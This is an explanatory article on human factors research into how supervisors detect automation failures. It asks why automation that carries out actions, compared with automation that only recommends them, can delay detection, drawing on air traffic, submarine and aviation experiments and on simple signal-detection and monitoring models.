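# How people detect automation failures, and why implemented actions can delay detection

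## What an automation failure is and how its detection is measured

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that a person could otherwise do. It holds aircraft at their altitude, steps through checklists in power stations and keeps cars in their lanes. In most of these settings a person supervises it and has to step in when it fails. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people and machines work together, have long measured how many failures supervisors notice, how quickly they notice them, and how well they then do the task by hand. They have also asked whether people do worse when the machine carries out an action than when it only proposes one.

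For example, an operator in a warship's control room might have to label every vessel on a display as a merchant ship, a trawler or a warship. One contact moves slowly and doubles back on its own track, as a trawler does with its nets out, but the software that assists the operator wrongly classifies it as a merchant ship. If the software only recommends labels, the word "merchant" appears beside the contact, and the warship's records don't change until the operator clicks to accept. If the software enters the label itself, the contact's symbol changes to the one for merchant ships, a line appears in the event log, and nothing else happens.

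The error and the evidence against it are the same whether the software recommends the wrong label for a contact or enters it. An operator who gets a recommendation still has to decide on the label, and does so with the wrong one in view. Once the software has entered the label, the operator has no decision left to make and catches the error only by going back to a contact that looks finished. Tatasciore and colleagues gave participants a task of this kind in a submarine experiment.

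### Four stages, and the line between advice and action

The usual terms for such differences come from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). Parasuraman and colleagues wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. Their model has four stages, based on how a person handles a task. Information acquisition gathers data, such as a contact's speed and bearing. Information analysis works on those data, for instance by projecting where the contact will be in ten minutes. Decision recommendation proposes an action, such as labeling the contact as a merchant ship, and action execution carries it out.

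The degree of automation rises both as automation reaches later stages and as the machine takes over more of the work at each stage.

Recommendation automation recommends a decision, while implementation automation carries out the action. A practical test is what happens if the person does nothing. If the wrong label stays out of the records, the software recommends, even if accepting the label takes a single click. If the label is entered after ten seconds unless the operator objects, the software implements, and the operator has ten seconds to veto. This second arrangement is close to the boundary between the two, but if the operator isn't paying attention, the wrong action goes ahead, as it would with a fully automatic system.

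An experiment can compare low and high degrees of automation without isolating the effect of implementing actions. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students controlled simulated air traffic and had to prevent conflicts, in which two aircraft were on course to come closer than 5 nautical miles laterally and 1,000 feet vertically. For half of the students, the automation highlighted every pair at the same altitude on converging paths, including pairs that would pass safely, and left the students to judge whether there was a conflict and act on it. For the other half, it ordered one aircraft of a conflicting pair to climb 1,000 feet and recorded this in the event log. When the automation failed, students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve the conflict.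 Neither group received recommendations, so this difference reflects the whole change from highlighting information to executing actions and can't be attributed to implementation alone.

### Wrong actions, missing actions and silence

Automation can do the wrong thing or leave the right thing undone. A wrong label in the ship's records is a failure of commission; a contact that the software should have labelled and passed over is a failure of omission. (Writers on automation bias use the same words for the person's errors: acting on bad advice is commission, and failing to act because no advice came is omission.)

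The distinction matters for detection because operators can check a wrong label on the display against the contact's track, but an omission leaves nothing to check. To detect an omission, they have to know what should have happened. In the air traffic experiment, all six failures that each student encountered were omissions. The automation failed to resolve a conflict or, in the lower-degree version, failed to highlight one. The experiment therefore provides only indirect evidence about wrong actions that automation has completed, such as ordering an aircraft to the wrong altitude.

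Some automation failures trigger an alarm. For example, a car whose cameras can no longer make out the lane markings in heavy rain alerts the driver to take over, so the driver only has to respond well. If the car instead follows badly painted markings out of its lane, it gives no warning. This is called a silent failure, and the person has to detect it without help. Griffiths and colleagues also used silent failures. An indicator on the screen showed whether the conflict automation was active, but it did not change when the automation failed. A tone sounded if two aircraft breached the minimum separation, but by then the participant had already failed to prevent the conflict.

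Several alarms can sound in a cockpit without any of them identifying a failure that is also present. MCAS, a system on the Boeing 737 MAX, pushes the nose down when the aircraft seems close to a stall. *Framing Automation and Human Error in the Context of the Skill, Rule and Knowledge Taxonomy* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) describes how the instrument failures that wrongly triggered MCAS also caused many other alarms and false readings. The pilots were already busy diagnosing those when MCAS acted.

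### Three classes of failure, and their overlap

MCAS also raises the question of what should count as an automation failure. In its original form, it activated when the measured angle between the wing and the oncoming air exceeded a threshold, the autopilot was off, and the flaps were fully retracted. It then trimmed the nose down for 8.5 seconds, and it repeated this for as long as all three conditions held. Given a false angle reading, it did what its programmers had specified. If only breakdowns inside the automation count as failures, then the sensor failed but MCAS did not.

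Skraaning and Jamieson (2023), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argued that so narrow a definition leaves out much of what operators face, and that a definition wide enough to take in any misunderstanding about automation explains little. Drawing on three aviation events, they proposed a taxonomy of three classes:

- Elementary automation failures are isolated faults within the automation itself, such as a programming error, broken hardware or a loss of power.
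- Systemic automation failures arise in the interplay of parts. A sensor feeds false data to software that then acts on them, as with MCAS, or two automatic systems work against each other.
- Human-automation interaction breakdowns are mismatches between the design and the people who use it, such as a hidden operating mode or misleading decision support.

They set human and organisational slips, inadequate training among them, apart in a separate category.

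It can be hard to assign a failure to a single category of the taxonomy. In *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Chiou (2024) gives the example of operators who do not know their automation well because of inadequate training. The taxonomy classifies this under human and organisational slips, but the training may be inadequate because a poor interface prevents people from learning on the job, which would make it an interaction breakdown too. Chiou would replace the exclusive categories with labels that can overlap, so that the people responsible for the different parts have to talk to each other. She also worries that the terms influence who gets blamed, because "automation failure" leads investigators to look at the technology and "human performance challenges" at the operator, while neither leads them to look at an organisation that knew of the problem and did nothing.

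A more pressing difficulty for studying detection is that the classes sort failures by mechanism, and different mechanisms can look alike to the operator. A conflict detector with a programming error and one designed to an inadequate standard both fail to warn when they should. The taxonomy is also not based on evidence that people notice one class sooner than another. Van Paassen and colleagues observe that operators care about function, so they regard any lost support or erroneous behaviour as an automation failure, wherever an engineer would locate the fault. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, similarly argues that interfaces should convey the automation's state both when it fails and when it performs as designed but a safety event still follows. For studying detection, an automation failure is therefore best defined by function, as any case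 in which the automation gives wrong advice, takes a wrong action or omits a needed one.

The mechanism still matters somewhat, because it affects whether a person can anticipate a failure. Pilots can learn that a sensor ices up in cloud, but participants have no pattern to learn when an experimenter's program skips two conflicts per session for no visible reason.

### What the measures capture

The miss rate is the share of failures that a person never detects. Detection is a mental event, so experimenters mostly have to infer it from what people do. Griffiths and colleagues measured return-to-manual accuracy, the proportion of conflicts left unresolved by the automation that the participant correctly resolved. A participant who resolved four of the six conflicts scored 67 per cent. The other 33 per cent equals the miss rate only if the participant resolved every conflict they noticed. A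 participant who spotted a pair of aircraft but wrongly judged that they would pass clear gets the same score as one who never looked at them.

A low miss rate means little without the false alarm rate, the share of sound cases in which the person intervenes anyway, because an operator who overrides the automation every time will never miss a failure. The air traffic simulation therefore included 18 near misses, pairs of aircraft at the same altitude that came close without breaching the minimum separation. Students with the lower degree of automation raised more false alarms, a medium difference (0.63 standard deviations). They may have been more willing to intervene, which would also have shortened their response times. Or they may have had more opportunities for false alarms, because they had to judge every highlighted pair, including near misses, while the other students had to intervene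 only when the automation did not act on a conflict.

Detection time is the time between a failure first becoming visible and the person's response to it. When the higher-degree automation in the experiment worked, it acted as soon as the participant accepted the second aircraft of a pair into the sector. Detection time for a missed action therefore starts at that acceptance, when an attentive participant could have noticed that the automation had not acted. For a wrong label, it starts when the label appears.

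The end point is harder to interpret when a study compares automation that recommends actions with automation that implements them. An operator can reject a recommendation with a click they were about to make anyway, but to undo a completed entry they have to find it, cancel it and enter the right one. Part of any extra time with implementation automation could therefore come from making the correction rather than from a lapse of attention.

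Return-to-manual response time is the time a person takes to do a task by hand after the automation has failed to do it. Griffiths and colleagues calculated it only for conflicts that participants resolved, because an unresolved conflict has no response time. A participant who catches two of six failures within ten seconds therefore has a better average than one who catches all six in twenty, so response time has to be read alongside accuracy. The two measures do not always show the same effects. The two groups of students differed in response time but not reliably in accuracy. Across both groups, when a participant's workload rose one point above his or her own average on a ten-point scale, that participant was 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict. For fatigue the figure was 1.40. Neither workload nor fatigue predicted response time.

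A slow response can have several causes, and the total response time does not distinguish them. For example, two controllers might each resolve a conflict 40 seconds after it becomes visible. One watches another part of the sector for 35 seconds, then sees the two aircraft and acts at once. The other sees them after 5 seconds, spends 20 working out whether their paths will cross, and waits another 15 in case the automation is about to move one of them. A display that drew attention to the aircraft would help the first controller but do almost nothing for the second, who noticed early but was slow to diagnose the problem and then hesitated.

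All of these readings could explain the 12.1-second gap in the air traffic experiment, and practice with the controls may also account for some of it. Students with the lower degree of automation resolved conflicts by hand throughout the session, while the others did so only when the automation failed. The experiment did not measure situation awareness, a person's current grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, which might have helped to choose between the readings. Eye tracking could show when participants first looked at the pair of aircraft. Asking them to press a separate key when they notice something is wrong, before they correct it, could separate the time taken to notice from the rest of the response time, though it would also remind them to be suspicious.

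### One failure or many

A general problem with these experiments is that participants expect the automation to fail. Each student had the explicit job of catching failures and encountered six in 90 minutes of simulated traffic, with automation that handled 80 per cent of conflicts correctly. Every three minutes, the task paused for questions, including one about how much the student trusted the automation. People often detect the first failure of a session poorly and later ones better, so an average over all six combines responses to surprising failures with responses to failures the student partly expected.

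In a single-failure design, the automation works without fault for a long stretch and then fails once, so every response comes from a person whom nothing in the session has warned. The drawback is that each participant supplies only one observation, caught or missed. If the true miss rate is 50 per cent, a group of 102 people (the size of each group in the air traffic experiment) gives an estimate accurate only to within about ten percentage points either way, and only about half of them supply a response time. The result also depends on one particular failure, which may happen to be easy or hard to see. With six failures each, the same group would supply 612 observations, which are not independent but are enough to study how performance varies within a person as well as between people.

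Sessions with many failures can also make people seem worse at detecting them than they would be at work. When a program scatters a fixed number of failures at random, participants can learn how often the automation fails but not when. In aviation and defence, reliability tends to depend on circumstances, and experienced operators learn which circumstances call for closer monitoring. The use of repeated, similar faults within one study is also part of the dispute over whether laboratory results hold for professional operators. Much workplace automation now runs almost without fault, so its supervisors are more like participants who see only one failure, except that their failure may come after months of faultless operation rather than an hour.

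## Why people miss failures, and why a completed action can hide one

When automation has worked for months, its supervisor has had almost nothing to notice. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that nobody can do such a job reliably. She wrote mainly about process plants, where operators who had once controlled the machinery by hand now watched a computer do it. Designers had automated the work because they thought operators were unreliable, yet they left those operators every task they did not know how to automate, including catching the automation's failures.

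### Bainbridge's ironies

People miss failures partly because their attention lapses. In vigilance experiments, people watch a display for rare signals. Bainbridge concluded from the experiments Mackworth reported in 1950 that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators log the readings doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Sharpe and Tyndall also call perfect vigilance impossible in a more recent commentary, *The Sustained Attention Paradox*. The half-hour figure is for displays on which almost nothing happens, so it does not apply directly to a controller busy with moving aircraft.

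Even an attentive operator may be unable to tell that something is wrong. A computer can make decisions faster than a person and use more variables, so the operator can't check in real time whether it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, the operator's judgement is a poor check on it.

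Automatic control can also hide the symptoms of a failure. Suppose a tank starts leaking while a controller is keeping its level constant. The controller opens the inlet valve further to make up the loss, and the level reads normal until the valve can't open any further. Bainbridge called this camouflage and wanted automatic systems to fail obviously instead of degrading gracefully.

After noticing a failure, operators need time to understand the plant's current state. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time. Manual skills also fade without use, so a formerly expert operator may overcorrect and then not know whether the plant or their own handling is causing the problem.

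Bainbridge thought that computer advice had these problems too. She wrote that an operator who follows a computer's advice reacts more slowly and in a less integrated way than one who works out the actions unaided, and gets no practice in thinking. Her account therefore predicts poor detection and recovery wherever automation replaces the operator's own reasoning, and that the most reliable systems will leave people least prepared. She based her argument on plant experience and other people's experiments, and reported no new data. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review with case studies from three domains, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

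### The out-of-the-loop account

Early experiments disagreed about whether people detect failures sooner when they control a system by hand than when they monitor it. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection, describes a study by Ephrath and Curry in which 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft without any outside view. The pilots took longer to detect a failure when they were controlling the affected axis by hand, and they missed failures only on axes they controlled this way. Kessel and Wickens found the reverse in a simpler task, tracking a moving target with a joystick. People who controlled the system detected changes in its behaviour faster and more accurately than those who monitored it.

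To reconcile the two results, Rouse conjectured that controlling a system helps a person detect a failure if it provides cues to the failure and leaves enough attention to use them. Otherwise, controlling only adds work. A person with a joystick can sense that the system has begun to respond differently, but a pilot landing blind in gusts may be too busy correcting one axis to notice a fault in that axis. This seems right, though the experiments differed in too many ways to confirm it.

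In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) examined how automation can reduce operators' understanding. Operators who are "out of the loop" no longer take part in the cycle of observing, deciding and acting, and they struggle to take over when automation fails. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to a loss of skill and situation awareness. They named three possible sources for the loss of awareness: lapses of vigilance and complacency, a shift from active to passive processing of information, and changes in the feedback that operators receive.

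Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, software that applies stored rules to reach a decision. After the system failed, slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness, and how much awareness operators lost depended on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the shift to passive processing was the most likely cause of this loss.

If Bainbridge's argument about vigilance is right, performance should get worse the longer someone has been on watch, whereas passive processing should impair even an alert supervisor in the first few minutes, because following someone else's decision builds a weaker picture of the situation than making one's own. If passive processing is the problem, leaving some decisions with the operator should also help preserve awareness. Endsley and Kaber (1999) examined this idea in *Level of automation effects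 on performance, situation awareness and workload* by varying the division of control in a simulated task. Researchers have since pooled many such experiments to see whether performance after failures falls as the degree of automation rises. The navigation result concerns decision time after a failure, which is return-to-manual performance, so it supports the account of slow recovery more directly than that of slow detection.

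### Parasuraman and Manzey's attentional model

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Research on the two had developed separately, with complacency studied mostly in people who monitored automated processes and automation bias mostly in people who used decision aids.

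Their model starts with a person's tendency to rely on the automation without checking it. This tendency depends on the person, including their attitudes to technology, and on the automation, including how reliable and consistent it has been. The situation then determines how much the tendency affects behaviour. A person who is tired or has several tasks at once has more reason to leave the automated task unchecked.

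The result is a bias in attention. People may look at the raw information less often or look at it without properly processing it, and in both cases they lose situation awareness. If the automation is right, the neglect does no harm, and the person learns that checking was unnecessary and tends to rely on the automation more. If it is wrong, the person may omit a necessary action or carry out a bad one. Noticing a failure then lowers the person's trust and makes them check more, at least for a while.

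This loop explains why a long period without failures could be dangerous even for conscientious people. Each time they skip a check and nothing goes wrong, the habit of not checking is reinforced, and no single omission feels like a lapse.

Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs under multiple-task load, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They concluded that it affects both novices and experts, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that automation bias occurs in both groups, in teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. That last claim is somewhat at odds with their own model, in which experience of failures changes behaviour. It is more plausible for warnings and ordinary practice than for training that exposes people to failures.

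### What changes when the automation acts

These accounts suggest reasons why a person might take longer to catch an error in a completed action than in a recommendation, and several of these reasons could operate together. None of the accounts depends on automation moving from advising to acting, though. Bainbridge worried about advice as well as control, Endsley and Kiris worried about control generally, and Parasuraman and Manzey treated the level of automation as one influence among several. The warship operator whose software labels a trawler as a merchant ship can illustrate the reasons.

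The simplest explanation is that operators have a reason to look at the contact when the software recommends a label, but not when it enters the label itself. If this is the main reason, eye tracking should show that operators first look at the contact later when the software enters the label. Prompting them to look at the contact, without hinting at its label, should remove most of the difference in detection.

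Operators who look at the data may still miss an error if they have no answer of their own to compare with the software's. Someone who has already thought "trawler" will see at once that "merchant" is wrong, while someone who reads the software's label first may explain away the slow track that doubles back. Experimenters could test this by having operators choose a label before they see the software's, while keeping the number and timing of looks the same. Any improvement in detection would then come from the comparison.

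Kerstholt and Passenier came close to such a test in an experiment that Gawron describes. They gave 30 maritime students one of two aids for diagnosing faults in a ship's systems. One aid required the students to enter values from the affected subsystems, and the other produced its diagnosis automatically. Both gave the same advice, but students with the automatic aid took more wrong actions. When the experimenters removed the aids, students who had entered values approached problems in a more structured way. This fits the idea that working towards an answer helps people judge one. But entering values also forces a person to look at them, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Also, neither aid carried out actions itself.

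A third possibility is that the display hides the error, because the contact now looks like any correctly labelled merchant ship. If so, marking machine-entered labels until someone reviews them should help, even if the automation stays the same. The delay should also shrink or disappear when a wrong action has a conspicuous effect.

In a 1968 simulator study by Vreuls and colleagues, also in Gawron's review, the autopilot sometimes stopped controlling the aircraft (a passive failure) and sometimes steered it slowly off course, by a quarter of a degree per second. Pilots missed 39 of 216 passive failures but only 5 of 216 slow drifts. Without a warning light, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to detect the passive failures and 7.2 seconds to detect the drifts. A wrong action that visibly moves the aircraft can therefore be easier to notice than a missing action, but a wrong label produces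 no such movement.

Automation that acts also frees time, which the operator may spend on other contacts. This explanation fits Parasuraman and Manzey's claim about multiple tasks. It predicts that the disadvantage of implementation will grow as other work increases and disappear when the operator has nothing else to do. In *Attention and Automation*, however, Young and Stanton argue that reducing mental workload is not necessarily good, especially if it was already manageable, and propose that people's attentional capacity shrinks when a task demands little. If they are right, taking away the other tasks could leave the disadvantage in place or even increase it.

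Finally, an operator may notice the suspicious track promptly but hesitate to correct it. The software has been right hundreds of times, and one odd track is weak evidence against that record. When the software only recommends a label, the operator has the same doubt but must resolve it before anything happens. Once the software has applied the label, the operator can leave it in place without making a decision, and changing a label that was right would create an error. If this explanation is correct, operators should look at the track on time but correct it late, and they should hesitate longer after longer runs of success. There is some evidence for the first prediction, since participants in one experiment consulted a checking tool on time but acted late.

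### An illustration: random looks and an approval step

Operators who look only occasionally can detect a failure late or miss it. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that an operator looks at a contact at random moments, on average once every 60 seconds, and that each look reveals a wrong label half the time. Successful looks then come once every 120 seconds on average, so the mean detection time is 120 seconds.

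If the error has to be caught within 90 seconds, for example because another crew will act on the label, the chance of missing it is exp(−90/120) = exp(−0.75), or about 47 per cent. This consists of the 22 per cent of cases, exp(−1.5), in which the operator never looks, and the 25 per cent in which they look at least once but fail to see the problem.

Suppose the software must ask for approval before it enters a label, and the operator catches half of the errors at that point. The operator may still catch the other half later, through the same random looks as before. If the two checks are independent, the operator misses 0.5 × 47 per cent of all errors, or about 24 per cent.

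The approval check and later checks are rarely independent, because the same person makes them with the same information. Errors that get past approval tend to be subtle, so later checks are also likely to miss them. Suppose half of all errors are plain, with an 80 per cent chance of being caught at each check, and half are subtle, with a 20 per cent chance. The average chance is still 50 per cent, but the operator now fails to catch 52 per cent of errors within 90 seconds without approval and 33 per cent with it. Approval still helps, but less than it would if the checks were independent, when the operator would miss 26 per cent.

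Approving can also change what the operator does next. Someone who approves hundreds of correct labels may start to click without reading, and may then regard each approved label as checked. If routine approval catches only 10 per cent of errors and the operator looks as often as before, the miss rate in the original example would be 42 per cent, hardly better than with no approval step. If the operator also looks half as often afterwards because the label seems settled, the miss rate would rise to 62 per cent, which is worse than with no approval step.

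The assumption that operators look at contacts at random favors implementation automation, because a real operator would probably look less often at contacts that already had a label than at those that still needed one.

### How much evidence a rational observer needs

People sometimes miss a failure because they see a sign of it but decide that the sign is not enough to justify intervening. Signal detection theory, a mathematical treatment of decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes between how well the evidence separates failures from sound actions and how much evidence an observer requires before intervening.

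The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable it is if the automation has failed than if it has worked. An observer who wants to minimise expected costs should intervene when this ratio exceeds a criterion, usually written β:

β = (probability of a sound action ÷ probability of a failure) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The first part means the observer requires more evidence when failures are rare, and the second lowers that requirement when misses are serious. If misses and false alarms are equally serious, β is 4 when one action in five fails, 99 when one in 100 fails, and 999 when one in 1,000 fails.

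The following illustration shows how often an observer who uses the best criterion would still miss a failure. It assumes fairly good evidence, with normally distributed readings that average two standard deviations higher for failures than for sound actions.

| How often an action fails | β if a miss and a false alarm cost the same | Failures missed | β if a miss costs 100 times as much | Failures missed |
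|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 4 | 38% | 0.04 | under 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 90% | 0.99 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 99% | 9.99 | 56% |

Within each set of misses, only the rarity of failure changes, while the observer's eyesight, attention and evidence stay the same. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, someone supervising a system that fails once in 1,000 actions should let almost every failure through, because nearly every apparent failure will be a false alarm. Even if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best available policy misses more than half of the failures.

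More evidence can meet a high criterion for intervening. If two independent signs are each ten times more likely during a failure than during normal operation, together they are 100 times more likely. That is just enough to justify intervening when one case in 100 is a failure and a missed failure is as bad as a needless intervention. An operator who notices something odd and waits for a second sign may therefore have a good reason for the delay.

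Completed actions can raise the criterion further. Overriding a correct recommendation may take only a moment's work, whereas reversing a correct action may disrupt everything that depends on it. If that makes a false alarm three times as harmful, β triples. Catching a bad action late may also prevent less harm, since some has already happened, and this raises β again. The operator's hesitation over the suspicious track could be a sensible response to both effects.

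### Whether infrequent checking is a fault

Moray and Inagaki objected on related grounds to the idea of complacency itself. In a 2000 passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they wrote that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals, when the fault may lie in poor system design. A person with several things to watch cannot watch them all continuously, so even someone who checks on an ideal schedule will miss some failures. A missed failure therefore does not prove complacency. Proving it requires a standard for how often the person should have checked, and evidence that they checked less often than that.

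One such standard weighs the effort of looking against the harm from delay. Suppose each look takes effort *c*, measured in the same units as harm, and always reveals a failure if there is one. If failures occur at rate *λ* and each causes harm at rate *L* until the next look, then looking at regular intervals of length *T* gives a combined effort and expected harm of *c/T* + *λLT*/2 per unit of time. The best interval is √(2*c*/*λL*). If failures become 100 times rarer, the ideal observer looks one tenth as often and takes ten times as long to detect each failure. Total harm from undetected failures still falls to a tenth because there are so many fewer of them, so a system can become safer even as detection gets slower.

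More reliable automation does not always justify less checking. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigned penalties to the way people divided their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and found that the optimal pattern of looks was the same however reliable the automation was. When the model was applied to earlier experimental data, penalties were higher for participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable. Their monitoring fell short of the optimum, but it became more efficient with time, which does not fit the idea that reliable automation had made them complacent. They may instead have been learning how to divide their attention.

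The main reply to Moray and Inagaki is that a policy can be rational given what an operator believes and still rest on a bad estimate. Operators don't know the failure rate and have to infer it from experience, but a run of successes is weaker evidence than it seems. A system that fails once in 100 actions has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 in a row without a failure. An operator who concludes from such a run that the software never fails will check far too little. In a 2012 conference paper that Aerossurance also discusses, Innes-Jones described operators as weighing the reduced workload against the perceived risk of failure, which can fall with experience even when the real risk stays the same.

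The operator does all the checking, but passengers or patients may suffer most of the harm from a missed failure. In an economic model from a paper by Mackowiak, people who can process only limited information prepare little for events that are improbable and require unusual actions. Under some conditions, society would be better off if they thought more about those events. Likewise, a level of checking that makes sense for the operator can be a poor compromise for everyone else.

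Even if people check automation as often as is rational, they can still be at fault for what they miss during a check. Parasuraman and Manzey's model includes people who look at the right information but fail to process it.

Moray and Inagaki's point about design still holds despite these replies. How much effort it takes to look depends as much on the display as on the person, and under the formula above, a rational operator would look about 40 per cent more often if that effort were halved.

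## Experiments that compare recommended with implemented actions

Tatasciore, Bowden, Visser and Loft compared recommended with implemented actions directly in *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022). In their submarine task, participants had to track the location and heading of nearby contacts, classify each contact, mark its closest point of approach (where it would pass nearest to the submarine) and dive when necessary. One group worked without automation, another received recommended actions, and a third had automation that carried out the actions itself. Late in the task, the automation misclassified contacts. The recommendation group received the wrong classifications as advice, while in the implementation group they took effect without anyone accepting them.

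Participants in the implementation group were less likely to detect the failure than those in the recommendation group. This is the most direct evidence that a completed action can make an error harder to notice, because the software made the same kind of error in both groups and only its authority to act differed. The extra steps needed to undo a completed entry are less likely to explain this difference in detection rates than they would be to explain a difference in response time.

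Part of the difference could still arise because participants who received recommendations had to choose a classification themselves. Someone who worked it out from the contact's track and ignored the advice would have got it right, perhaps without concluding that the software had failed. This hardly matters for safety, since the correct classification goes into the records either way, but it does matter for theory, because recommendation automation might protect people by making them decide rather than by making them better monitors.

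Until the failure, implementation seemed better than recommendation. Both kinds of automation lowered workload. Participants who received recommendations did better on the work the automation supported, but worse on the rest of the task than people with no automation. In the implementation group, performance on the automated work was perfect by default, and the rest of the task did not suffer. Reading and judging recommendations probably took time away from other work. If judging them is also why more people in the recommendation group detected the failure, the effort that helped them detect it near the end of the session probably hurt their other work throughout.

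### Missing a failure with situation awareness intact

According to the out-of-the-loop account, a loss of situation awareness causes both poor detection of automation failures and poor recovery from them. In the submarine experiment, the implementation group detected failures poorly but showed no loss of situation awareness or return-to-manual performance compared with people who had no automation.

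The implementation group classified contacts less accurately than the group without automation immediately after the failure. Return-to-manual performance could still have been intact if most of the inaccurate classifications were the software's own errors, left uncorrected because nobody had noticed them. Someone who doesn't know that the automation has failed has not yet gone back to working by hand. Tatasciore and colleagues likewise warned that performance may suffer until operators detect the failure.

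These results suggest that participants still understood the situation and could do the work, but did not go back to contacts that looked finished. That fits two of the explanations for delayed detection: implementation removes the reason to look at a contact, and the display makes a wrong entry look like a right one. It fits less well with the idea that passive processing weakens a supervisor's overall understanding of the task.

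The case against the out-of-the-loop account is weaker than it first appears, though. The awareness result comes from comparing implemented actions with no automation, whereas the detection result comes from comparing them with recommended actions. Ruling out awareness as a cause of the difference in detection would require showing that the implementation group was as aware as the recommendation group. Failing to find a loss of awareness also doesn't show that there was none. And a general measure of awareness may miss what an operator needs to notice to detect a particular error. For example, an operator can know where every vessel is without noticing that one of them keeps doubling back.

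In *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, Sethumadhavan had 72 participants control air traffic with a collision detection system that worked at one of four levels: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, or action implementation. When the automation was unreliable, participants with the higher levels took longer to detect upcoming collisions than those with information acquisition. Sethumadhavan assessed awareness by how far participants monitored various attributes of the aircraft, and awareness of altitude and destination accounted statistically for the delay. Those attributes help a controller judge whether two aircraft will meet. So awareness may well explain missed failures when the measure covers the specific evidence that would reveal them.

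This kind of statistical analysis can't establish that low awareness caused the delay, because people who are slow to find collisions may also take in less about each aircraft. The comparison is also between the higher levels and information acquisition, so it doesn't show whether implementing an action made things worse than selecting one.

When Sethumadhavan gave the participants another scenario in which the automation failed, those with higher levels of automation still had lower situation awareness and were slower to detect the problem, according to her account quoted in General Aviation News (2009). She had expected that experiencing one failure would make people more careful.

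### Highlighting conflicts and resolving them

The air traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues gives a better idea of the size of the effect. The automation highlighted possible conflicts in one version and resolved them in the other, and it failed to do so for the same six of 30 conflicts in both.

Students with automatic resolution were on average 12.1 seconds slower to respond than students with highlighting, a standardised difference (*d*) of 0.46. The gap was a little under half the typical spread between individuals, which works out at about 26 seconds. If response times in both groups were normally distributed with that spread, a randomly chosen student with automatic resolution would be slower than a randomly chosen student with highlighting about 63 per cent of the time. The average delay is long enough to matter to a controller, but the two groups overlapped a great deal.

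The share of missed conflicts that students resolved did not differ reliably between the types of automation (*p* = .14). If the type of automation had no effect on accuracy, about one experiment in seven would still show a difference at least this large. The experiment therefore does not show that automatic resolution leads people to miss more conflicts.

Trust differed much more than speed did. Students with automatic resolution trusted their automation 0.95 standard deviations more than students with highlighting did, although both kinds of automation failed on the same conflicts. They may simply have found automatic resolution more useful, because students with highlighting had to judge each pair themselves.

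The rest of the data doesn't support the idea that overtrust caused the delay. Trust did not predict response time, either between students or relative to each student's own average. Across both groups, when a student's trust rose by one point, that student was 1.36 times more likely to resolve a missed conflict. Griffiths and colleagues suggested that rising trust might reflect a better sense of what the automation would and would not do. In an earlier experiment with the same automatic resolution and 102 participants, they had instead found that rising trust came before slower responses, particularly among people who already trusted the automation most. Because these results conflict, it is unclear how trust affects the response to a failure in this task.

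Engagement is a somewhat more plausible explanation. Among students with automatic resolution, responses were 3.39 seconds faster for each point that engagement was above average on the ten-point scale. These students also tended to report less engagement than those with highlighting, though the difference was borderline (*p* = .05). This pattern would make sense if engaged people keep checking aircraft that the automation should have handled. But the link between engagement and speed was one of many associations the researchers tested, and it disappeared when they analysed both groups together.

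The results fit less well with the idea that automatic resolution leaves people with too little to do. When workload rose one point above a student's own average, students with automatic resolution were 1.51 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict. Those with highlighting were 2.02 times less likely, and took 5.76 seconds longer when they did resolve one. Extra work hurt performance in both groups, and the type of automation did not reliably change the size of the effect.

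Lack of initial skill probably doesn't explain the 12.1 seconds. All the students had first judged 560 pairs of aircraft in an hour-long manual task, then resolved conflicts by hand in a 30-minute practice scenario. The groups' skills could still have diverged afterwards, when only the students with highlighting kept practising.

### When the highlighting fails

A second air traffic experiment, in which 192 participants each encountered only one failure, gave strong evidence that a higher degree of automation does not always make failures harder to catch. Some participants had only highlighting, some had only automatic resolution, and others had both. For those with both, either the resolution failed alone or both failed together. The table compares the share of participants in each group who missed the failure with the share among those who had only automatic resolution.

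| Automation provided | What failed | Difference in miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic resolution only | Resolution | (baseline) |
| Highlighting and resolution | Resolution only | 0.08 lower |
| Highlighting and resolution | Both | 0.15 higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 0.42 higher |

When highlighting still worked, participants detected the failed resolution 23.6 seconds sooner than those who had no highlighting. The display marked the two conflicting aircraft, so participants did not have to find the conflict themselves to notice that the aircraft had not separated as they should have.

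Participants with highlighting alone had the least automation and had to resolve every conflict by hand, yet when the highlighting failed, they missed the failure far more often than those whose automation normally did everything. They seem to have used the coloured aircraft to decide where to look, and so to have paid little attention to unmarked pairs. This is a form of automation bias in which people treat the absence of an alert as evidence that nothing is wrong.

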